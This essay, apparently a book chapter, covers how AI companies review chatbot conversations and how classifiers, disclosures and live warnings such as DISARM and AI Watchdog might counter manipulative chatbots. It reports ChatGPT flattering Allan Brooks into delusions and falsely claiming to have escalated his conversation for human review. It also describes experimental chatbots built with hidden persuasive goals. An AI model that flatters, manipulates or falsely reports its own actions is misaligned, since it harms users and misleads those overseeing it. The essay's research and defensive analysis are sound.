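OpenAI's software scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user is breaking the rules. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages in context, including the rest of the conversation and the user's behaviour over time. If someone asks how to get a knife past the guards at a courthouse, for example, this context could help the reviewer tell whether the user is a novelist or a defendant who has spent the past week complaining about a witness.

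The reviewer may dismiss the flag, decide that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for a longer investigation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on sharing content and closed accounts among the possible consequences. Users can appeal and can start a review themselves by reporting content. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

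Human judgement can be the hardest part of reviewing live conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of an 18-year-old in Canada. Staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police. Eight months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Some employees had urged senior leaders at the time to alert the police, according to the news site The Peak.

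OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time before it refers them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account. She also disclosed that the killer had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. Closing an account may therefore not stop a determined user.

Looser criteria will probably also send the police to more people who meant no harm. OpenAI had warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, as MobileSyrup (2026) reports. The company made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals involved a real threat.

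Bans are far more common. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (about 11%) succeeded. That percentage doesn't measure the error rate for all bans, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal and some wrongly banned users don't appeal. Spending five minutes on each ban would have taken reviewers 950,000 hours, so software probably made most of these decisions with little human help.

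### Dangerous users and manipulative chatbots

In all these cases, the company is judging the user. Users misled by a chatbot have usually broken no rule, so a search for rule-breakers won't find them. If Tom discovers that the shopping assistant frightened Ruth into buying the Alto, closing her account would only harm her further. He needs different evidence to find cases like hers and different remedies to address them.

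| | Dangerous user | Manipulation by the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer looks for | Threats, plans for violence, attempts to get around safeguards | Flattery, false claims, pressure, a hidden sales goal |
| Useful evidence outside the conversation | The user's other conversations and accounts | The operator's instructions, commissions, replies to other users |
| Possible remedies | Warning, restriction, ban, referral to the police | Correction, refund, new instructions, retraining |

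The companies examine how their models behave, but mostly to improve future versions. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. Internal documents show contractors training the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. This work may well protect more people than any other kind of review, since one change to a model affects every later conversation. But the contractors don't see usernames, so they have no direct way to warn the person whose conversation they are reading.

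Users can also report a model's behaviour, for example by emailing Anthropic about harmful or inaccurate answers or pressing a thumbs-down button, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an independent summary of the company's rules. Reporting works only if users notice a problem, and most people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiments did not.

### Why most flags are wrong

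Because most users won't complain, a company that wants to find manipulative conversations has to look for them. Reviewers can't read every conversation, so the company would need a classifier, a program that flags likely cases. Rare cases are hard to find even with a good classifier.

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, and the model manipulates the user in 1,000 of them. The classifier flags 90% of the manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and recognise 70% of the real cases they read.

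| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations flagged | 90% of 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest conversations flagged | 2% of 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Share of flags that are right | 900 out of 20,880 | 4.3% |
| Time needed for review | 20,880 × 5 minutes | 1,740 hours |
| Manipulative conversations recognised | 70% of 900 | 630 |

The classifier raises about 22 false alarms for every correct flag because honest conversations are much more common than manipulative ones. Reading all the flagged conversations would take one person nearly a year of full-time work. The classifier misses 100 manipulative conversations, and the reviewers dismiss another 270.

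Reviewers would also uphold some false alarms. If they upheld only 5%, they would label 999 honest conversations manipulative, more than the 630 manipulative ones they caught. The company could still send all 1,629 users a note suggesting that they double-check the advice, but it would be unwise to retrain a model on these verdicts because most of them would be wrong.

The company could raise the classifier's threshold for flagging a conversation. Suppose it then flags 60% of the manipulative conversations and only 0.2% of the honest ones. About 23% of its flags would be right and review would take 217 hours, but the reviewers would find 420 manipulative conversations instead of 630. That might be a sensible trade if the usual harm is that someone buys a vacuum cleaner they don't need, but it would be much harder to defend if the chatbot were persuading people not to take their medicine.

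Alternatively, the company could review a random 1% of conversations. These 10,000 conversations would include about ten manipulative ones, and reviewers would recognise about seven. Finding each case would take roughly 119 hours, compared with less than three hours using the original classifier. A random sample is still useful for estimating how common manipulation is, although with only about ten cases the estimate would be rough. It can also reveal tactics the classifier wasn't trained to find.

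Random samples work much better when manipulation is common, as it may be if an operator has told its chatbot to push a product. If Ruth's assistant sells the Alto unfairly in one in ten conversations, Tom can read a hundred random conversations in a little over eight hours and recognise about seven bad ones. Those seven are enough for him to know that the instructions must change, even though he hasn't found every victim.

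One in a thousand is a reasonable rate for illustration, given OpenAI's estimates. In a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. The chatbot may not have caused these conditions, and Georgetown Law (2025) criticises OpenAI for not explaining its method in detail. But 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, and spending five minutes on each would take about 47,000 hours a week, even with no false alarms. Santa Clara University notes that only 0.01% of messages contained such signs, so they would be even harder to detect with a classifier that judged single messages.

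A correct flag can also come after Ruth has paid. Software can act sooner. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. But without a human reviewer, every false alarm would affect a user.

### What a classifier can recognise

The 90% and 2% in the example are probably too optimistic for manipulation. In the *Hidden Puppet Master* experiment, existing detection tools mostly failed to predict how far people's beliefs had moved. Tools for narrower problems may do better. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether a language model could spot signs that a user was forming a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot. The model judged each dialogue five times, and the researchers combined the verdicts using three thresholds, from tolerant to conservative. The model could detect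 such a bond from either the user's messages or the chatbot's, sometimes as early as the user's first message.

Early detection would help, but a flag on the user's first message can only show what the user wants from the chatbot, because the chatbot hasn't yet done anything wrong. The test also used only 30 dialogues, all written by Anthropic's model Claude. Even a perfect score on so few dialogues would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of either 2% or 5%, and in the example above that difference would mean about 30,000 more false flags.

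Some harm may not appear in any single message. Morrin argues in *JMIR Mental Health* that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, even if the chatbot never writes anything overtly unsafe. To see that deterioration, a reviewer would have to follow a conversation over days or weeks. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 1,250 words in a five-minute review, but Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words.

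### Allan Brooks's report to OpenAI

On 6 May 2025, Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi after watching a video with his son. Milton (2026) describes in *Man vs. Machine* how the chatbot praised his passing thoughts until he believed he had founded a new branch of mathematics. It told him his theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments, and he wrote to security agencies to warn them. Soon he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, barely eating, and watching for a black van he thought would take him away. Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* that he had no history of mental illness.

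Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was delusional, and it told him he was not. When his brother told him to snap out of it, the chatbot explained why his brother was wrong. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a similar pattern in other cases, where a chatbot keeps affirming someone's grandiose ideas without the pushback a friend or therapist would give.

A second opinion freed Brooks. He had already consulted Google's chatbot Gemini, which replied that if the theory worked he would be a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he asked again, presenting the discovery as a hypothetical case, and Gemini estimated a near-zero chance that it was real.

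Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts, which Brooks gave Adler permission to read. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now", and later that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". Neither statement was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no way to send a conversation to staff or to check whether software had flagged it. Such false assurances are dangerous because someone who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it.

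Brooks didn't believe them and wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and how to manage what it remembered. When he asked for the case to go to the safety or legal team, he received a message about chatbots' factual errors that suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. A third attempt went no better. Milton quotes another reply, apparently from a person, that acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". But Adler saw no sign that, several emails into the exchange, the reports had reached anyone who could change things.

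Brooks had noticed the problem, described it clearly and supplied evidence, which is all that a user making a complaint can be expected to do. Adler accepts that support staff receive a huge number of messages and that many staff aren't equipped to deal with people in crisis. Those are good reasons to give them a quick way to pass such cases on.

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also ran part of the transcript through classifiers that the company had developed for research with MIT. In one conversation of more than 200 messages, they flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% for telling him he was special, according to Milton. Landymore points out in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had made these classifiers public earlier that year but had not said whether it used them to monitor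 ChatGPT.

Milton goes too far in concluding that OpenAI "had everything it needed" to prevent what happened, because Adler ran the classifiers on a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. To find out whether they would have worked as an alarm, someone would have to run them on ordinary conversations from the same weeks. If the model was flattering everyone, thousands of harmless chats might have scored almost as high. OpenAI could probably have narrowed the search by looking for high scores in extremely long conversations, since few people spend 300 hours with a chatbot in three weeks. Adler's complaint to Nolan that the warning signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" therefore seems fair, even if the classifiers alone would not have been enough.

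OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, for example by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks in long sessions. In summer 2025 it released GPT-5, which it had designed to flatter people less. It says that later changes, made with more than 170 mental-health experts, reduced unsuitable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. If those figures hold in everyday use, the changes will have helped many more people than individual reviews could, but they would not help another user whose complaint gets a reply about personalisation settings.

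Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. Among other things, he wants an independent monitor to audit the company, and he wants ChatGPT to report suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts.

### Alerting someone who can help

OpenAI introduced a limited form of such alerts in May 2026, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). An adult user can nominate a friend, relative or carer, who must accept the role. If software detects that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they agree that the user may be in serious danger, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, with advice on checking in but no quotations from the chat.

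The reviewer is a human in the loop in the strict sense, and OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. An hour can be a long time in a crisis, so ChatGPT also refers users to helplines. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive similar alerts, also without access to the conversations.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses a dilemma of this kind to train engineers and ethics reviewers. A panicking user asks a chatbot to keep the conversation private, and trainees discuss whether it should alert someone anyway and, if so, whether it should tell the user. Trusted Contact avoids much of the dilemma because users choose the contact in advance, when they are calmer, and learn that an alert may follow. But some of the people who most need it will never sign up. It also covers only self-harm, so it would probably not have alerted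 anyone to Brooks's delusions.

Anthropic's main response to signs of self-harm on its own app is a classifier that scans conversations with Claude and triggers a banner with helpline details, without depending on a human reviewer. The banner also appears in conversations about fiction that centres on suicide. These false alarms do little harm, since a novelist can ignore a phone number, so the company can tolerate many of them. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns raised in other ways, such as user reports.

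Calling the police is a much riskier response. According to TechIssuesToday, OpenAI said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because the conversations are private and police visits could cause harm. Nolan describes one fatal visit. In April 2025, the father of Alex Taylor, a ChatGPT user with delusions, called the police hoping for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

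### What review costs in privacy

In the worked example, staff had to read 19,980 honest conversations to find 630 manipulative ones. Some of those conversations would be about divorces, debts or illnesses. The contractors in Project Lily sometimes read whole conversations. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats. Government agencies can also ask for stored conversations. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 such requests for content in the first half of 2026, which is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

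Many people object when they find out. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger in 2025 at the news that reviewers could send threatening conversations to the police. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of chats.

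It is less clear whether review changes what people disclose. Anger and lawsuits don't show whether users share less, and if most users don't know about the reviewers, the reviewers can't have made them more guarded. Researchers could test this by reminding a random half of volunteers that staff may read their conversations, then comparing what the two groups reveal about their health or money. People with the most to hide might hold back the most, including those with suicidal thoughts, whom reviewers most want to help.

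One remedy is to ask for consent. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must inform users. But a notice in a privacy policy tells people little about what they are agreeing to. It would be better to ask during the conversation, with a button that sends it to a human reviewer. This would provide what ChatGPT falsely offered Brooks. The button can't protect people who suspect nothing, so a company would still need another way to find their conversations.

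Redaction removes names, addresses and other identifying details before anyone reads the text. A distinctive story can still identify the person who told it, and the reviewer may need the details that were removed. If software deletes Ruth's description of her home, Tom won't know that she has no carpets, and the assistant's ten messages about a carpet brush will look to him like ordinary product advice.

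In aggregate analysis, software counts patterns across many conversations and staff see only the totals, as in OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis. This method can reveal patterns that no single transcript can show, such as the assistant treating machines that earn no commission more harshly. But staff can't use totals to help an individual in trouble, and someone still has to read a sample of conversations to check that the software is counting correctly.

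The most private option is to run the classifier on the user's device. It could warn Ruth about a suspicious sales tactic without sending her conversation to any reviewer. But it would not have the commission list, and the company would learn nothing about its assistant unless she chose to report the problem. False alarms would also go straight to users, who would see about 22 mistaken warnings for every correct one at the rates in the worked example. Most users would soon ignore the warnings.

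## Telling users about the persuasion while it happens

Whether Ruth would ignore a warning about her shopping assistant depends partly on what she learns from it. She might learn only that she is talking to an AI. Or she might learn its aim, for example that it has instructions to sell the Alto, or the tactic it is using at that moment, such as giving the Alto five warm sentences and a cheaper rival one flat one. Researchers have tested all three. Telling people that they are talking to an AI usually makes little difference, while telling them its aims and tactics can greatly reduce its influence. But the largest reduction came from a system with inside knowledge that an independent monitor would lack.

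Such warnings rest on the idea of persuasion knowledge, which is what people know about how and why others try to influence them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the theory in 1994. Someone who recognises an attempt to persuade them can treat what they hear as coming from an interested party and examine it more critically. Once Ruth knows about the commission, "most buyers choose the Alto" sounds like a sales line. The theory also predicts that a disclosure will fail if it tells people only what they already know, such as that a car dealer wants to sell cars.

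### An AI label and a statement of purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two disclosures in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults. They followed the method of Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments and chose 60 policy issues on which chatbots had been relatively persuasive. Each participant rated a policy, talked for two to six rounds with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen.

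| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The label was hard to miss because participants spent at least ten seconds before the chat on a page with the EU's badge for AI-generated content and a notice that they were about to talk to a chatbot. A banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group also read which position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions, and a warning that it would not admit to persuading them. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

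Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. But disclosing the purpose reduced persuasion by about 6.8 points, after adjustment for people's starting opinions.

Participants' other answers fit the theory of persuasion knowledge. Those who had read about the chatbot's purpose were more aware that it was trying to persuade them, argued against it more in their heads and found it more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. In the transcripts, 15.5% of them used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", about twice the share in the other groups. These objections are useful evidence because they are harder to explain as attempts to avoid looking gullible, which may affect the final ratings of people who have just read a warning. But the researchers measured awareness after they measured opinions, so they can't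 show that greater awareness caused the resistance.

### Why the label added little

Of the participants who saw no label, 98% knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% wrongly remembered seeing a label. The label therefore gave almost no one new information. Since 2 August 2026, a few days after the experiment ended, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform users that they are talking to an AI. The experiment suggests that this rule will do little to limit persuasion by chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

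Labels can also fail to reduce persuasion even when they tell people something new. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Only 31% of the group without a label thought an AI had written it. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label changed that effect by only about a tenth of a point compared with no label. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

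Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. They asked 955 people to discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers introduced the model as an AI to some participants and as an "expert" to others. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in other beliefs by about 5, and the drops did not differ significantly between the two introductions. The test was imperfect because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. But excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the conclusion.

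This is probably because learning who produced an argument doesn't make it weaker. These messages relied on evidence, and a statistic about student athletes is just as relevant whether a person or a program supplies it. Similarly, Ruth could learn that she is talking to software and still not know about the commission.

Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not necessarily match its effect on their opinions.

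In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate a chatbot that argued against it. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among people who knew the chatbot was an AI, and by about 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a student. The second group also saw their partner as more neutral. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. Still, the result suggests that an AI label can matter when the subject is personal and users would otherwise believe they are talking to a person. The Reddit users who argued with AI accounts posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim were in that position.

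### Why half the effect survived

Even after reading the chatbot's instructions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants moved 6.3 points towards its position. Inattention explains some of this, since only 79% of them correctly recalled the disclosure. The researchers estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, assuming it had no effect on the rest. By that estimate, about a third of the usual shift would remain even if everyone paid attention.

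The quality of the arguments probably explains more. An automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, compared with 62% for the newer GPT-4o given similar instructions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. People who knew about the chatbot's agenda still learned true facts in favour of the policy, and they can reasonably change their minds a little because of those facts while allowing for the ones an advocate leaves out. The experiment can't show whether halving the effect was too much caution or too little.

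In another experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026, *Just the Facts*) told 132 people who believed a conspiracy theory that an AI would try to change their minds. The conversation reduced their belief by about as much as it did without the disclosure. The study could have missed a modest effect of disclosure, but it would probably have detected a halving of the reduction in belief. Of the many variations the researchers tried, only instructing the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments substantially weakened the AI's persuasive effect.

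The difference may come from what people could work out for themselves. A chatbot's purpose is fairly obvious when it disputes a belief that someone has just described, but a chatbot that volunteers interesting facts about a tax policy is easier to mistake for a neutral guide. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants also read that the chatbot had instructions to conceal its goal, which gave them another reason to distrust it. They saw its purpose, its method and this instruction together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

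The result also may not apply to Ruth's situation. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiments, a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, combined with "Sponsored" labels, reduced persuasion only slightly, and the reduction was statistically uncertain.

### The price of admitting it

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also asked participants about the campaign behind the chatbot. Those who had been shown the chatbot's purpose found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more in favour of penalising it, for example by holding it publicly accountable. Both differences were about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The AI label alone produced neither difference.

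These effects are small, but they give even an honest campaign a reason not to disclose its aim. It would lose half its persuasive effect and some goodwill, while a rival that conceals the same aim loses nothing unless someone finds out. Few campaigns or shops are likely to disclose their aims voluntarily. A rule that applied to all of them would remove the rival's advantage, and operators who had to publish their instructions might also write less aggressive ones.

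### Pointing out each tactic

A user who knows the chatbot's aim still has to notice how it pursues it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes DISARM, an interface that marks manipulative tactics as they occur. The researchers tested it on 488 people in the United States who asked a chatbot for advice on an everyday topic. The chatbot, which they adapted from the one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had a harmful hidden goal. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority.

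DISARM first appears after the chatbot's third reply. A notice in the middle of the screen warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply (emotional, cognitive or social). From then on, a small tag marks each reply that contains a tactic. If the user opens the reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting the user and what hidden motive it may serve. A separate summary, modelled on a nutrition label, counts the manipulative replies and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

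Only the first notice and a short tutorial are compulsory. The researchers had tried an earlier version on 12 people, who preferred the short tags and mostly ignored a permanent panel listing everything DISARM had found. One had felt pressured by the chatbot without knowing how, and the tags made the pressure clearer.

Without DISARM, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.30 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. With it, they moved 3.30 points, or 78% less. Results varied a lot between participants, and some people's beliefs still moved a long way even though they saw the warnings. The warnings lowered participants' opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than they lowered participants' intention to follow its advice.

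The difference between 78% and half does not show that naming tactics works better than disclosing a purpose. The two experiments used different chatbots and topics, and DISARM reveals the hidden motive as well as the tactics. The researchers did not test those two parts separately.

The chatbot's design may also have made DISARM look more effective. The chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. If the warnings led people to object more, the chatbot would then have pushed them less, which would explain some of the 12-point difference. A commercial assistant might respond to objections by pushing harder.

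### How warned users pushed back

The researchers classified all 1,927 messages that participants with DISARM sent. They identified 16 ways of responding, which fall into five groups. A message could belong to more than one.

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | Thanking the chatbot for a useful idea |
| Disputed the advice | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
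| Tried to change how the chatbot behaved | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Expressed doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

People disputed the chatbot's claims roughly six times as often as they challenged its motives, even though DISARM was displaying those motives. Disputing the claims may be a sensible way to get better advice. Ruth, for example, would learn more about the Alto by asking her assistant for independent noise tests than by asking whether the assistant was manipulating her.

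Participants who more often carried on without resisting also moved further towards the chatbot's goal. That doesn't prove arguing back protects people, because those who find the advice unconvincing have more to argue about. The researchers also left the control group's messages out of this analysis, so it can't show whether DISARM increased resistance. Some of the messages without resistance came before the first notice.

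Pushing back repeatedly is tiring, and the researchers argue that users should not have to resist persuasion alone. If someone objects or asks for a balanced view, the system could drop its hidden objective or pass the conversation to an assistant without the same incentive, so that Ruth would need to complain about the sales pitch only once.

### What DISARM knew

DISARM based its warnings on the chatbot's own plan. Before writing each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, if any, and which hidden motive to serve. The researchers call this an "oracle" design and chose it to test the effect of warnings without a detector's mistakes.

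An outside monitor would have only the text of the conversation. The researchers also tried working from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and a language model classified the same replies. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.35 to 0.49 between the two researchers and 0.01 to 0.11 between the model and the researchers, and the team abandoned the classifier.

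The 78% reduction therefore shows what warnings might achieve if someone supplied nearly complete information about the manipulation. No browser extension could now get that information from the text alone. The operator of Ruth's assistant could supply much of it, but has a financial reason not to. Even a cooperative operator might not have all of it, because when a model flatters people as a result of how its developer trained it, there may be no secret instruction to disclose.

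### A separate watchdog

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a monitor without this inside knowledge. Their AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits beside the chat window while a separate model reads each exchange. When the model detects a manipulative tactic, the dog barks, names the suspected tactic and displays a question to prompt reflection.

The 150 participants planned a week in Paris and researched a presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained a scripted tactic, and participants made a choice after each one. In one reply, the chatbot warmly praised a hotel and gave a single plain sentence to another that was cheaper and had higher ratings. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. Two groups received prebunking, a briefing on manipulative tactics before encountering them. Two others received warnings during the conversation.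 One group of each kind also had to write something, a form of cognitive forcing.

| Help from AI Watchdog | Followed the steered recommendations | Flagged the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning at the time, which users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
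| Warning at the time, which required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warnings that participants could dismiss changed their choices by a statistically significant amount compared with no help. Most participants flagged nothing, and none of the differences in flagging was statistically significant.

The researchers had expected the warnings that required a reply to work best. They suggest that writing the reply may have distracted people from the advice, though they did not measure attention. People could also get past the box by typing anything. But the gap between the two kinds of warning, 53.7% against 63.0%, could be due to chance, as could the gap between the dismissible warnings and the briefings. With only 30 people in each group, the study gives fairly good evidence that a simple warning is better than nothing, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

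The hotel choice shows the benefit most clearly. Half the group without help (15 people) chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings (4 people). Most of the other choices were less clear-cut because participants only accepted or declined a suggestion, and declining a good museum because the chatbot used flattery first is not an improvement. Some of the overall reduction may therefore reflect a general reluctance to accept suggestions rather than better judgement.

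### Resisting without recognising manipulation

People with dismissible warnings made different choices, but they flagged hardly more manipulative replies than people without help, and they did not report seeing more manipulation afterwards. A warning can change someone's choice without helping them recognize manipulation. Suppose a warning appears while someone is choosing a hotel. It interrupts their habit of accepting the chatbot's recommendation, so they check the reviews, find that the other hotel is cheaper and better liked, and book that one. They can do all this without deciding whether the chatbot was manipulating them.

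The flagging rate may also have been low because flagging took an extra click and participants had little reason to flag a message that a live warning had just identified. That would help explain why the groups with live warnings flagged fewer messages than the groups with briefings. It doesn't explain why they reported no greater awareness at the end, although a study of this size could easily have missed a modest difference.

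A company that judged warnings by how many users reported manipulation might therefore discard a warning that worked. It would do better to measure what users choose, preferably when one option is clearly worse, and to include some honest recommendations to check whether users have begun rejecting those too.

A monitor that changes people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation is itself influencing them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call it "a second layer of persuasion" and want independent auditors to examine such monitors. For example, if the maker of a rival vacuum cleaner paid for Ruth's watchdog, the watchdog might warn her whenever the assistant mentioned the Alto.

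### False alarms and habituation

Even without bias, AI Watchdog often made mistakes. In the group with dismissible warnings, it missed an average of 1.3 of the ten scripted tactics and raised about four alerts on the other 18 replies. Roughly one alert in three was false according to the researchers' script, though a few of the replies that triggered these alerts may have been manipulative by accident.

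Manipulation was unusually common in these conversations. If it appeared in only one reply in 100 and the detector performed just as well, users would receive about 26 false alarms for every correct warning, and the detector would flag more than a fifth of the honest replies.

The detector also had an easier task than it would have in ordinary use. For the hotel choice, the researchers told the chatbot to write two or three warm sentences about one option and a single plain sentence about the other. They told the detector to look for almost exactly that imbalance. This probably helps explain why the detector did so much better than DISARM's abandoned classifier, which had to recognise subtler tactics.

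People can become less responsive to warnings they see often, even correct ones, an effect called habituation. Most of the evidence comes from computer security. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline, and a brain-imaging study in which people disregarded far fewer warnings when these appeared at a quiet moment instead of in the middle of a task. But a chatbot warning often has to interrupt a task, because it is most useful just before the user decides.

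Participants have used AI Watchdog and DISARM for only one session each, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study of disclosures. A barking dog that seems novel for half an hour might become irritating by the end of the week. It may be better to interrupt people rarely and save the warnings for decisions that matter. For example, Ruth could see a notice about the commission when the assistant first recommends the Alto and again before she pays, but not after every message.

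Warnings can also encourage people to stay in a conversation they should leave. The DISARM researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes a manipulative chatbot seem safe to use because something is monitoring it. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment could not show how many would have left. Ruth might do better to close the window and read an independent test than to argue with the assistant for another ten minutes.

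### Distrust of accurate information

A warning can also make people resist sound advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held at least one common economic misconception, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer for a US citizen. ChatGPT, instructed not to deceive anyone, argued for the consensus view among economists. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed.

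On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after the strongest warning, so the warning made the correction 28% less effective. People who read this warning wrote more and argued more, much like the participants who learned of the chatbot's purpose in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but here they were resisting a correction. A warning about the speaker can make people more critical without helping them tell good arguments from bad ones.

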